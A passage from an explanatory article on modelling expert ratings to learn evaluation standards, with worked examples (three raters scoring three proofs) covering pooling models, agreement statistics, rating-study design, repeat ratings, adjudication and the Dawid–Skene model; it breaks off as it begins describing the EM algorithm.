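# Learning validation standards from expert ratings: one shared model, one model per rater, or both

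## What it means to learn a standard from ratings

Learning a standard from ratings means building a system that predicts how experts would judge a solution's validity or quality, based on their judgments of earlier solutions. This is needed for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a research proposal or replying to a distressed patient. Someone who knows the field has to judge each solution. Each of these experts, or raters, applies a standard, which is a rule, often unstated, for giving a solution a verdict or a score. AI developers rely heavily on such ratings to train and test language models.

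Experts often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before they discussed their scores, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Experts disagree in mathematics too. The First Proof project pays mathematicians to grade AI solutions to research problems, and graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch. Some answers were so close to that threshold that *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten.

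A system that learns from expert ratings can fit one standard for all the experts, a separate standard for each, or a shared standard with individual adjustments. The right choice depends on why the experts disagree and what the system's users want to know.

### Three experts, three proofs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen score three proofs of the same theorem, P, Q and R, from 0 to 100.

| | P | Q | R | Rater's own mean |
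|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Chen | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean of the three | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The three proofs have the same mean score, so the mean doesn't rank them. It also doesn't represent anyone on the panel, since each rater thinks some proofs are better than others. Ana and Ben both put R first and P last, in steps of ten points. They differ only in strictness, with Ben giving every proof 30 points more than Ana does. Chen ranks the proofs in the opposite order.

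Chen's scores cancel out Ana's and Ben's combined because Chen spaces the proofs twenty points apart, while Ana and Ben space them ten apart in the opposite order. If Chen had scored them 70, 60 and 50, the means would have been 60, 63.3 and 66.7, and R would have won. A majority vote on each pair of proofs puts R first, two to one, with either set of Chen's scores. Subtracting each rater's own average to correct for strictness doesn't break the tie in the means, because Ana's and Ben's scores both become −10, 0 and +10, Chen's become +20, 0 and −20, and each proof's total is zero.

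### Why raters disagree

Chen's reversed ordering could have several causes, and nine scores cannot tell them apart.

It could be a random slip. Perhaps Chen was tired and missed a line of R, and would score it differently next week. Slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters of text, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) contrasts such slips with systematic disagreement, which comes from stable biases or ambiguous instructions and persists on a second reading.

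Ana and Ben differ in strictness, the simplest systematic difference between raters. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this level noise and illustrate it with a tough judge and a lenient one. They call slips occasion noise. Pattern noise is their term for differences in how judges would rank the same ten cases, and they consider it the largest source of noise in many settings.

However, pattern noise covers two situations that a learning system should treat differently. In the first, Chen has a fact wrong. Suppose R relies on a published lemma and Chen mistakenly remembers a counterexample to it. Chen will mark down every proof that uses the lemma until someone produces evidence that it holds. In the second, Chen has a different view of what matters. Suppose R spells out every step, P leaves most of them to the reader, and Chen values brevity. Ana has no fact to offer that would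 oblige Chen to change that view.

Experts may disagree because they hold different standards, not just because some of them make mistakes. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) came close to testing this. They asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the answers were divided. They then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. People who had simply missed a flaw would usually change their verdict once someone pointed it out, so mistakes are a poor explanation for the disagreement. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure ones to accept the proof, which suggests that people pick up standards from their part of the field. However, people tend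 to defend verdicts they have already given, and the study used only one proof.

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They agreed strongly about the proofs that used standard methods but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered atypical. This suggests that mathematicians share a standard for most of their ordinary work and disagree about atypical arguments.

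*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) relies on the same pattern to argue for a single shared standard. Its method starts with interviews of senior experts, who may differ on hard cases but whose reasoning, according to the paper, has a remarkably consistent structure. A small team turns the interviews into written criteria and refines them until outside experts can apply them consistently. This procedure keeps what raters can agree on, so it produces some of the eventual consistency.

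In practice, a set of ratings mixes these sources of disagreement. Baig and colleagues recorded pairs of researchers discussing their differences over proposals and sorted the causes. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 21%, the two weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The largest category, at 23%, was differing empirical expectations, for instance about whether a technique would generalise. Those are disagreements about facts, so somebody will turn out to be wrong, but nobody yet knows who. Until the facts are known, a system that learns from the ratings can do little except treat these disagreements as differences in standard. The next section covers how to collect ratings that separate these causes.

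### Three kinds of model

A model has to predict ratings of solutions that nobody has rated yet, so it needs some description of each solution. We write g(s) for the prediction about solution s from a model fitted to everyone's ratings, and hᵢ(s) for the prediction from a model fitted only to rater i's ratings.

A global model predicts the same rating whoever the rater is (statisticians say "complete pooling"):

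predicted rating = g(s)

A per-rater model uses only that rater's own history ("no pooling"):

predicted rating = hᵢ(s)

Partial pooling mixes the two:

predicted rating = wᵢ · hᵢ(s) + (1 − wᵢ) · g(s)

The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as rater i supplies more ratings; a later section shows how to compute it.

Suppose each proof is described by a single number c, which measures how fully it spells out its steps, with c = 1 for P, 2 for Q and 3 for R. The best straight line through all nine scores is flat, so the global model predicts 63.3 for any proof. The per-rater lines are 30 + 10c for Ana, 60 + 10c for Ben and 100 − 20c for Chen. For a fourth proof that spells out its steps as fully as R, the per-rater models predict 60 for Ana, 90 for Ben and 40 for Chen. Partial pooling with a weight of one half predicts 51.7 for Chen, midway between the prediction from Chen's own line and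 the global model's prediction.

The per-rater lines fit perfectly, but this is weak evidence that they capture what each rater values. With only three ratings per rater, any feature that rises steadily from P to R, such as length or the number of references, would fit just as well. Chen may dislike completeness or may dislike long bibliographies, and the two guesses will give different predictions for the next proof. Partial pooling limits the error from a wrong guess by pulling it towards the group, but it can also make a correct guess less accurate. If Chen does prize brevity, 51.7 is a worse prediction than 40.

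*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) describes partially pooled models as using the data to determine how much information to share across raters. The estimates approach those of separate models when raters vary a great deal, and those of a single model when they vary little. But all six models in the paper assume that each item has one true label, and they mostly pool or separate the raters' patterns of error around that label. Good results from these models would not show that partial pooling works for raters who hold different standards.

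### What the system should predict

"Predict the rating of R" can mean predicting at least four things. The first is the hidden true verdict on whether R is valid. The ratings are only evidence of that verdict, and the majority can be wrong. If the lemma in R is false and only Chen knew it, the correct verdict is "invalid", whatever Ana and Ben scored. The second is the panel's average rating, 63.3. The third is the spread of opinion, which for R runs from 40 to 90. The fourth is a named expert's rating, such as Chen's 40.

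The best model depends on what we want to predict. In the example, the global model's prediction of 63.3 equals the panel's average rating, but its root-mean-square error on the individual ratings is 17 points. Predicting whether Chen will sign off on a proof requires Chen's own model, or a partially pooled one if Chen has given few ratings. Predicting how widely the panel's ratings will vary requires a prediction for each member or a model that outputs a whole distribution.

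When the target is a hidden verdict, the system gives one answer per solution, as a global model does, but it has to track which raters make which errors, because a careful rater's vote should count for more. Xu and Jurgens found that none of the disagreement-aware methods in their survey pools raters completely, even though some output a single consensus label.

Two of these targets are easy to misuse. The panel's average depends on who is on the panel. If a fourth rater scored exactly as Chen does, the means would become 67.5, 62.5 and 57.5, and P would rank first. That is acceptable if the panel represents a group whose collective opinion counts, such as a journal's editors, but arbitrary if the raters were chosen only because they were available. The hidden verdict is a suitable target only if such a verdict exists. When Ana and Chen disagree over completeness and brevity, no further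 evidence about the proofs will show which of them is mistaken, and a system built to find the truth will treat the minority's view as error. *NUTMEG* (2025) raises this objection to models that take consensus to be correct, and proposes estimating a separate true label for each relevant subgroup of raters.

### Measuring agreement

Before choosing a model, researchers usually measure how much the raters agree. The simplest way is to compute raw agreement, the share of solutions on which two raters give the same verdict. With a pass mark of 65, Ana rejects all three proofs, Ben accepts all three, and Chen accepts only P. Ana and Ben agree on none of the proofs even though they rank them in the same order, while Ana and Chen agree on two of the three even though they rank them in opposite orders.

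Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For Ana and Chen both are two thirds, so kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 for the other two pairs, because Ana and Ben each give a single verdict throughout, which always makes kappa zero or undefined. Paun and colleagues list related faults in chance-corrected measures: the chance term grows too large when one verdict dominates, and two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

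Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and numerical scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For scores, Dₒ is the mean squared difference between ratings of the same solution, and Dₑ is the mean squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Ana, Ben and Chen have a Dₒ of 866.7 and a Dₑ of 650, so their alpha is −0.33. Ana and Ben alone have an alpha of −0.29, even though they rank the solutions in the same order. Subtracting each rater's own mean raises the pair's alpha to 1 but leaves the full panel's at −0.33, so differences in the raters' means explain the pair's low alpha but not the panel's.

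The same trap appears in real data. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on every scale and worst on whether a response was clear about the AI's limits, where alpha was −0.203. The researchers took the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Their other figures fit better with raters scoring at different levels. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses and to a similar 96% of those that Rater A had scored 4. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, was also slightly positive on this scale (0.087). It would have been negative if the raters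 had moved in opposite directions.

The interviews show that A and C applied different criteria, although their ratings alone make C look like a stricter version of A. C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and few did. A was satisfied if a response made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Subtracting C's mean would have hidden this difference. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings yields a score that matches no expert's clinical judgment. Their study included three psychiatrists, who explained their approaches after the rating was done, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

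Slips can also produce low agreement among people whose standards are identical. Suppose two raters share one standard for yes-or-no verdicts, but each slips independently often enough to contradict their own earlier verdicts 25% of the time, the inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite. They will then agree with each other only 75% of the time, and if they accept half of the solutions, their kappa is 0.5. Two perfectly consistent raters whose standards differ on a quarter of the cases could have the same kappa. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) therefore distinguishes reliability, meaning a rater's consistency whatever their stance, from disagreement between raters. Measuring reliability requires the same person to rate the same solutions more than once.

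The instructions given to raters also affect how much they agree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank AI-written research reports and found 55% agreement. They had told the experts to go by their own preferences, so some of the disagreement was to be expected. High agreement does not guarantee sound ratings either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in labels can bias later analyses even when raters agree closely. If Ana and Ben had both overlooked a false lemma in R, their matching orderings would have made the mistake harder to notice.

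## Collecting ratings that show why experts disagree

If each solution gets one score from whichever expert is free, nobody can tell afterwards, even with statistics, whether a low score came from a weak solution, a strict rater, an unusual standard or a moment of inattention. The team collecting the ratings therefore has to plan how to separate these causes. It writes and pilots criteria, gives some solutions to several experts, and asks each expert to rate some solutions twice. It stores every rating with the rater's identity and reasons, and before the work starts, it decides how to handle disputes.

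### Writing and piloting the criteria

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* derives its criteria from interviews in which senior experts look at actual AI outputs and explain which cues, comparisons and hypothetical changes drove each verdict. For political neutrality, the result was a flowchart in which raters first decide what type of question the user asked, then apply the rules for that type. Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail. Raters choose a verdict from a fixed scale and write a reason next to it.

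Other experts, few of whom took part in the interviews, then apply the protocol without seeing one another's ratings. They test the criteria more fairly than the people who wrote them, who already know what they meant. The team measures the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and aims for at least 0.67. If agreement is lower, senior experts look for ambiguous wording and revise it. On items set aside for a final check, two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 when classifying types of source, 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on the direction of political lean.

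A shared rubric often achieves much less than that. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a tournament in which experienced forecasters rated the usefulness of other forecasters' written rationales from 1 to 5. The organisers had refined the rubric over four seasons. Among 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, the mean kappa was 0.24 and the mean correlation was 0.33. Merging the five points into two lowered the mean kappa to 0.12. Some of the agreement came from a shared preference for long rationales. Average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy.

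A pilot should also use solutions from the same sources as the main study. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed more about whether a response was clear about the AI's limits when GPT-5 had written it than when Grok-4 had. Their ratings deviated from the panel mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's. A pilot on one model's outputs can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well experts will agree about another's.

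### Why raters need solutions in common

Suppose Ana rates only proof S and Ben rates only proof T.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | not rated |
| Ben | not rated | 70 |

We can model each score as the proof's quality plus the rater's leniency. If Ana and Ben are equally lenient, T is 20 points better than S. If Ben gives every proof 30 points more than Ana does, as in the earlier example, T is 10 points worse. Any assumed gap in leniency fits the scores perfectly. More data of the same kind won't help. If two groups of raters score separate piles of solutions, you can add ten points to the quality of every solution in one pile and subtract ten from the leniency of everyone who rated it without changing any predicted score.

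One more rating resolves this. If Ana gives T a 40, Ben is 30 points more lenient and S is better than T by 10 points. This assumes Ben would rank the two proofs in the same order as Ana, which he can test by rating S. A score of 80 would confirm it. If he gives S a 60 instead, Ana prefers S and Ben prefers T, so either their standards differ or one of them made a mistake. To find out which, someone has to rate a proof again.

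Random assignment is a partial substitute for overlap. If Ana and Ben each rate a large random sample of proofs from the same pool, their samples will have about the same average quality, so a difference between their mean scores will mostly reflect strictness. But if each rates only 20 proofs and each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 3 points. Random assignment also doesn't directly show how the two would rank the same proofs.

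Two raters don't have to share any solutions, as long as other ratings link them. If each rater and each solution is a dot, and each rating is a line between two dots, the design is connected when you can get from any dot to any other along the lines. The rater models that correct for strictness, which a later section covers, need a connected design, but the connection can easily be lost when only part of the data is analysed. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors in the UK. The full data set was connected, and so were three trial selections of three sittings each. But the eighth and ninth sittings alone fell into 19 separate subsets, and examiners in different subsets could not be compared. An analysis of a single examination station failed for the same reason. A team that plans to analyse one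 topic or one month separately should therefore check that this part of the data is also connected.

A simple method is to list all pairs of raters and assign solutions to each pair in turn. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes this method and extends it to larger groups. Six experts form 15 pairs. With 60 solutions, each pair rates four and each expert rates 20, so every expert shares some solutions with every other expert, and each solution needs two ratings.

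*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a common practice in which raters label one shared set to establish agreement and then may each continue alone on their own subset to save time and money. The shared set connects the raters, but if one becomes stricter after the split, the data can't show whether that rater's scores fell because of the change or because the later solutions were worse. Spreading the shared solutions over the whole period helps distinguish the two.

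The shared solutions should also vary in quality. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) includes a panel of four experts who had only six counselling sessions in common. Their overall ratings were within one point of each other 94% of the time, yet alpha was 0.24, which the paper attributes to how little those sessions varied. Alpha measures disagreement relative to the spread of all the ratings, which is small when the sessions are similar.

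### Splitting the variation into parts

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that dates from the 1960s, divides the variation in scores by source. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the equations for people who complete several tasks and have several raters. With solutions in place of people, and with repeat ratings added, the model is

score = overall mean + solution effect + rater's strictness + rater-by-solution difference + repeat noise

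The solution effect is how far above or below the mean raters in general would place the solution. The rater-by-solution difference is how much more or less a particular rater likes the solution than the solution effect and the rater's strictness would predict. This difference recurs whenever the same rater sees the same solution, while repeat noise varies each time.

Suppose we have ratings from two panels and subtract each rater's mean to remove differences in strictness. Solution effects have a variance of 4 on both panels. On the opinionated panel, rater-by-solution differences have a variance of 2 and repeat noise has a variance of 1. On the erratic panel, these variances are 0 and 3, so the raters share one standard but apply it inconsistently.

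Two raters' scores for the same solution share only the solution effect, so they correlate at 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57 on the opinionated panel and 4/(4 + 0 + 3) = 0.57 on the erratic one. No amount of ordinary agreement data will distinguish the panels. If the same rater scores a solution twice, the two scores also share the rater-by-solution difference, so they correlate at (4 + 2)/7 = 0.86 on the opinionated panel but still at 0.57 on the erratic one.

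These correlations set the agreement ceiling, the best score a model can reach. A perfect global model captures every solution effect and nothing else, so its correlation with a single rating is the square root of the correlation between raters. A perfect per-rater model also captures the rater-by-solution differences, so its ceiling is the square root of the correlation between a rater's scores and their own earlier scores.

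| | Opinionated panel | Erratic panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of a rater with their own repeat | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Ceiling for a global model | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling for a per-rater model | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Per-rater modelling could help a lot on the opinionated panel. It could not help on the erratic panel and would probably do harm, since a model fitted to one rater's few scores would learn some of the noise. Even on the opinionated panel, 0.93 is only an upper limit, because a rater's preference for a solution can be perfectly stable and still depend on something missing from the model's description of it.

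The table also shows that a global model can correlate with a rater's scores at 0.76 even though two raters correlate at only 0.57, because each rater adds individual preferences and noise to the comparison and a perfect global model adds neither. This contradicts an assumption that Boguslav and Cohen describe as widespread in language processing, that a system cannot do better than the agreement between its human raters.

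For the forecasters in Karvetski and colleagues' study, the mean correlation of 0.33 implies a ceiling of about 0.57 for a global model. The ceiling for per-rater models could be anywhere from 0.57 to nearly 1. The published reliability figures don't narrow this range because they compare different raters, not the same rater at different times. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that when each rater scores each item only once, rater-by-item variation can't be separated from residual error.

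The same variances help a team decide how to spend its budget. If the aim is to rank solutions by what raters in general would think, the reliability of an average over n raters who each give m ratings is

reliability = 4 / (4 + 2/n + 1/(n·m))

for the opinionated panel. Three experts rating once each give 0.80, while one expert rating three times gives 0.63, because repetition averages out slips but leaves that expert's preferences in place. The gains from extra raters also shrink quickly, from 0.57 with one rater to 0.73 with two and 0.80 with three. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same pattern in essay scores, where the largest gain came from adding a second rater. Two human raters and two essay tasks gave a coefficient of 0.81, and two AI raters gave 0.71. Repeats are therefore a poor way to improve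 an average. Their use is in finding out what the disagreement consists of.

Whether the rater-by-solution differences count as error depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model raters, explains that if the raters are a fixed set rather than a sample from a larger population, these differences are part of the quantity being measured. A journal that wants to predict its three editors' opinions should therefore treat their individual preferences as signal. Such preferences count as error when a benchmark uses three experts to represent a whole profession.

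The accuracy of these variance estimates depends on how many items the raters have in common. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) splits the variation in 239,521 expert ratings of biomedical papers. Judges' strictness accounted for 26% of the variance and differences between papers for 18%. When the model let each judge weight a paper's attributes differently, judge effects rose to 61%, and papers and journals together fell to 7%. Randomly shuffling the attributes cut the share due to individual weighting from 49% to 0.6%, so overfitting is unlikely to explain it.

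However, the 61% is probably too high. The judges attached the attributes themselves, as tags such as "new finding", so a judge who uses a tag in an unusual way will appear to have an unusual standard. The judge, paper and journal shares add up to 68% of the variance, but the model explains only 42% by the paper's own fit statistic. The ratings covered 193,128 papers, so at least three quarters of the papers had only one rating, which left little overlap between judges. The platform's scale also starts at "good", which leaves little room for ratings to differ between papers. The finding that judges differ in more than strictness looks sound, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

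### What repeat ratings have found

Few researchers collect repeat ratings. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They then ran the experiment behind the 25% inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, and again two weeks later. The workers disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with one another 33.3% of the time, which suggests that most of the apparent disagreement between raters came from individual raters' inconsistency.

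That is closer to the erratic panel than to the opinionated one, but it may not carry over to experts. The participants were crowdworkers, and the researchers had picked texts on which earlier raters disagreed, where even a careful person might give different answers at different times. The researchers also tried, without success, to use the two kinds of agreement to sort texts into subjective ones, where people differ consistently, and ambiguous ones, where people also contradict themselves. Two trained researchers who labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward barely agreed on some tasks, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. Repeated ratings can show how much of a panel's disagreement is stable, but this experiment does not support using them to classify individual items.

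A study with more committed raters found more stability. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A typical rater rejected only about 7% of their own. Reviewing labels this way is an easier test of consistency than labelling again from scratch, because raters can find their own good explanations convincing a second time.

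Chew and colleagues conclude that the raters' individual interpretations describe this task better than a single shared truth does, but their evidence of distinct standards is weaker than this suggests. By their own criterion, labellers and labeller-reviewer pairs would have to account for much more variance than items do. The variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. The largest component, at 1.16, was how readily each reviewer accepted anybody's labels, which is a form of strictness. The pairs also include people reviewing their own labels, so some of the 0.23 may come from people finding their own reasoning convincing. They also warn that two raters could agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

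Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a classifier could recognise the same four raters from their labels and explanations. It picked the right rater 57% of the time from a single example, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. The raters therefore have stable habits, but some of these are habits of writing. Surface features such as the length of an explanation and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify the rater 50% of the time, so a system could learn to imitate a rater's writing without learning which proofs that rater would accept.

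Language-model judges need repeats too, because their outputs vary from run to run. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) had a Claude Opus model grade the same banking presentations twice in each of two rounds of testing. The intraclass correlations between the two passes were 0.77 and 0.78. In each round, most of the overall shift between passes came from a single grading session, as if everything graded in that session had received the same bonus or penalty. This finding is tentative because it rests on only two rounds, but it is a reason to spread repeats over several sessions.

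Experts who rate an item again after a few minutes may remember their score, and a memorable proof may need a much longer interval than a short text. But Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, one of them over a month. They chose two weeks.

A modest number of repeats can be enough to describe the panel as a whole. With 40 repeated solutions, a measured self-correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.75, which excludes the opinionated panel's 0.86. In the design with six experts and 60 solutions, seven repeats per expert would be enough and would raise the total from 120 ratings to 162. Measuring each expert's consistency separately would take far more repeats.

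### When experts change their criteria

Repeat ratings are hard to interpret if the expert's standard changed between them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) named this change criteria drift. According to the summary of its finding in *RubricCraft* (2026), people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes the criteria, and some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs people have seen. For example, a mathematician may have no view on proofs that cite nonexistent lemmas until an AI system produces one.

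Later work accepts drift and tries to use it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that builds scoring rules from examples instead of asking the user for them at the start. The user looks for what solutions with the same score have in common and how they differ from solutions with other scores. The resulting rules must account for every solution in the set. This gets harder as the solutions become more varied, because criteria interact and edge cases multiply.

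A rater's new criteria may be no better than the old ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds grew more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and in at least one case they rewarded length and apparent effort over factual accuracy. Raters can also get tired. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the paper attributes to criticism being expressed indirectly. In later batches, confusion rose across all pairs of labels, which looks more like the rating process getting worse than raters changing their views.

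A team can tell these cases apart by mixing some early solutions into the final batch. Suppose Ana rates ten early proofs again. If all ten scores fall by about five points, Ana has become stricter, and a five-point correction will fix it. If only the proofs that cite unpublished results fall, Ana has adopted a new criterion, and the old scores for such proofs no longer represent Ana's standard. If the scores move up and down with no pattern, Ana is probably tired or the proofs are hard to judge. A new criterion should also start to appear in Ana's written reasons.

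When the criteria change, the team can have the affected solutions rated again or record which version of the criteria each rating used. Otherwise, a rater who has thoughtfully changed their mind will look careless. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* lets the criteria change during the pilot but fixes them before developers tune the automated judge to match the experts' labels, so the criteria are never changed to suit the judge.

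### Settling disputes or keeping them

The usual way to handle a dispute is adjudication, in which someone chooses a single label for the final dataset, often called the gold set. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a senior expert settles each disputed item, and persistent disputes about one criterion prompt a revision of its wording. Items on which experts disagree at a deep level, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", go to a larger group that follows the same guidelines. If that group can't agree either, the majority decides, so even these items end up with a single label. The paper acknowledges that this discards ambiguity that may be meaningful, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels.

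Adjudication works well for mistakes, such as misreading a solution or not knowing of earlier work, because an adjudicator can usually settle the disagreement by pointing to a passage or a reference. It also produces a single label, which gives developers a clear target and suits decisions that need one answer, such as whether to publish a proof.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) objects to adjudication, majority voting and protocols designed to maximise agreement because they treat consensus as truth. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that variation among raters is information worth keeping. When raters hold different standards, an adjudicator adds another standard that overrides theirs. For Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, adjudication would lose the most information in some of the most dangerous cases. Their ratings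 deviated from the panel mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. An adjudicated score would hide this difference from whoever has to choose between the two priorities.

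But keeping all dissent means keeping slips too, and there will be many if experts are anything like Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers. The simplest check is to ask the dissenter to rate the solution again, without a reminder of the first score. Suppose Ana scores a solution three points above its general standing, after correcting for strictness. On the opinionated panel, two thirds of such a gap is stable on average, so Ana's second score should still be about two points high. On the erratic panel, the expected gap in the second score is zero. These extra ratings should not go into the estimate of repeat noise, which needs repeats chosen at random. Scores that stand out are more likely than others to contain a slip, so a sample of disputed ratings makes experts look less consistent than they are.

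If the dissent survives, the team can show each expert the other's reasons and ask again, much as Inglis and colleagues did with their mathematicians. Hiding who wrote which reason, as in the dataset that Chew and colleagues used, makes a junior expert less likely to defer to a senior one. Even then, agreement can rise either because arbitrary differences disappear or because meaningful ones do, as *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) points out about showing raters an AI system's suggested labels.

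For this reason, the first, independent ratings should stay in the dataset, with any revised ratings and the adjudicated label in separate fields. A team that keeps only a gold label can't recover Ana's, Ben's and Chen's scores from it. With the individual ratings, the team can still compute a majority vote or an average, and can fit a global model, per-rater models or a mixture. Storing the extra fields costs almost nothing compared with paying experts for their time.

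## Inferring a shared verdict from raters who make different errors

A proof either has a fatal gap or doesn't, even if nobody has confirmed which. To infer a hidden verdict like this from ratings, a system has to estimate how far to trust each rater. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in medicine, where doctors may record different answers about the same patient and the true answer is unknown. Their model, now called Dawid–Skene, uses the ratings alone to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and weights the verdicts accordingly.

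### Weighing the verdicts

The model has two ingredients. One is the prevalence, the share of all solutions that are valid. The other is a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict when each verdict is the true one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the matrix comes down to two numbers: how often the rater accepts valid solutions (sensitivity) and how often the rater rejects invalid ones (specificity). The model also assumes that raters err independently of one another once the true verdict is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

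P(valid | all verdicts) ∝ prevalence × product over raters of P(rater's verdict | valid)

The formula for "invalid" is the same, with 1 − prevalence in front.

Suppose half of all proofs are valid. Ana judges 90% of proofs correctly, and Ben and Chen each judge 60% correctly, whether or not the proof is valid. Ana calls a proof valid, and Ben and Chen call it invalid. If the proof is valid, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is invalid, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the proof is valid is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, even though the majority rejected it.

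The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A verdict from a rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds in its favour by a / (1 − a), which is 9 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben or Chen. If Ben and Chen both disagree with Ana, the odds favour her verdict by 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1. It would take six raters like Ben to outweigh Ana.

The prevalence of a category can affect the inferred verdict as much as the raters do. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but only 20% of items belong to it. The model gives category 1 a probability of 0.11. If both categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, so the annotators' error rates alone are enough to overturn the majority, and the low prevalence strengthens that result.

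A full confusion matrix also shows how often a rater makes each kind of error, which a single accuracy figure does not. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 95% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. This rater's rejections are much stronger evidence than their acceptances, because a rejection multiplies the odds of invalidity by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, while an acceptance multiplies the odds of validity by only 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene, which estimates a full confusion matrix for each annotator, beat a rule with one weight per annotator by 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points of accuracy, and majority vote by six to seven. Some of the annotators were adversarial, and without them its advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

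### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

At the start, nobody knows how accurate the raters are. If we had the true verdicts, we could count each rater's errors, and if we had the error rates, we could infer the verdicts. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

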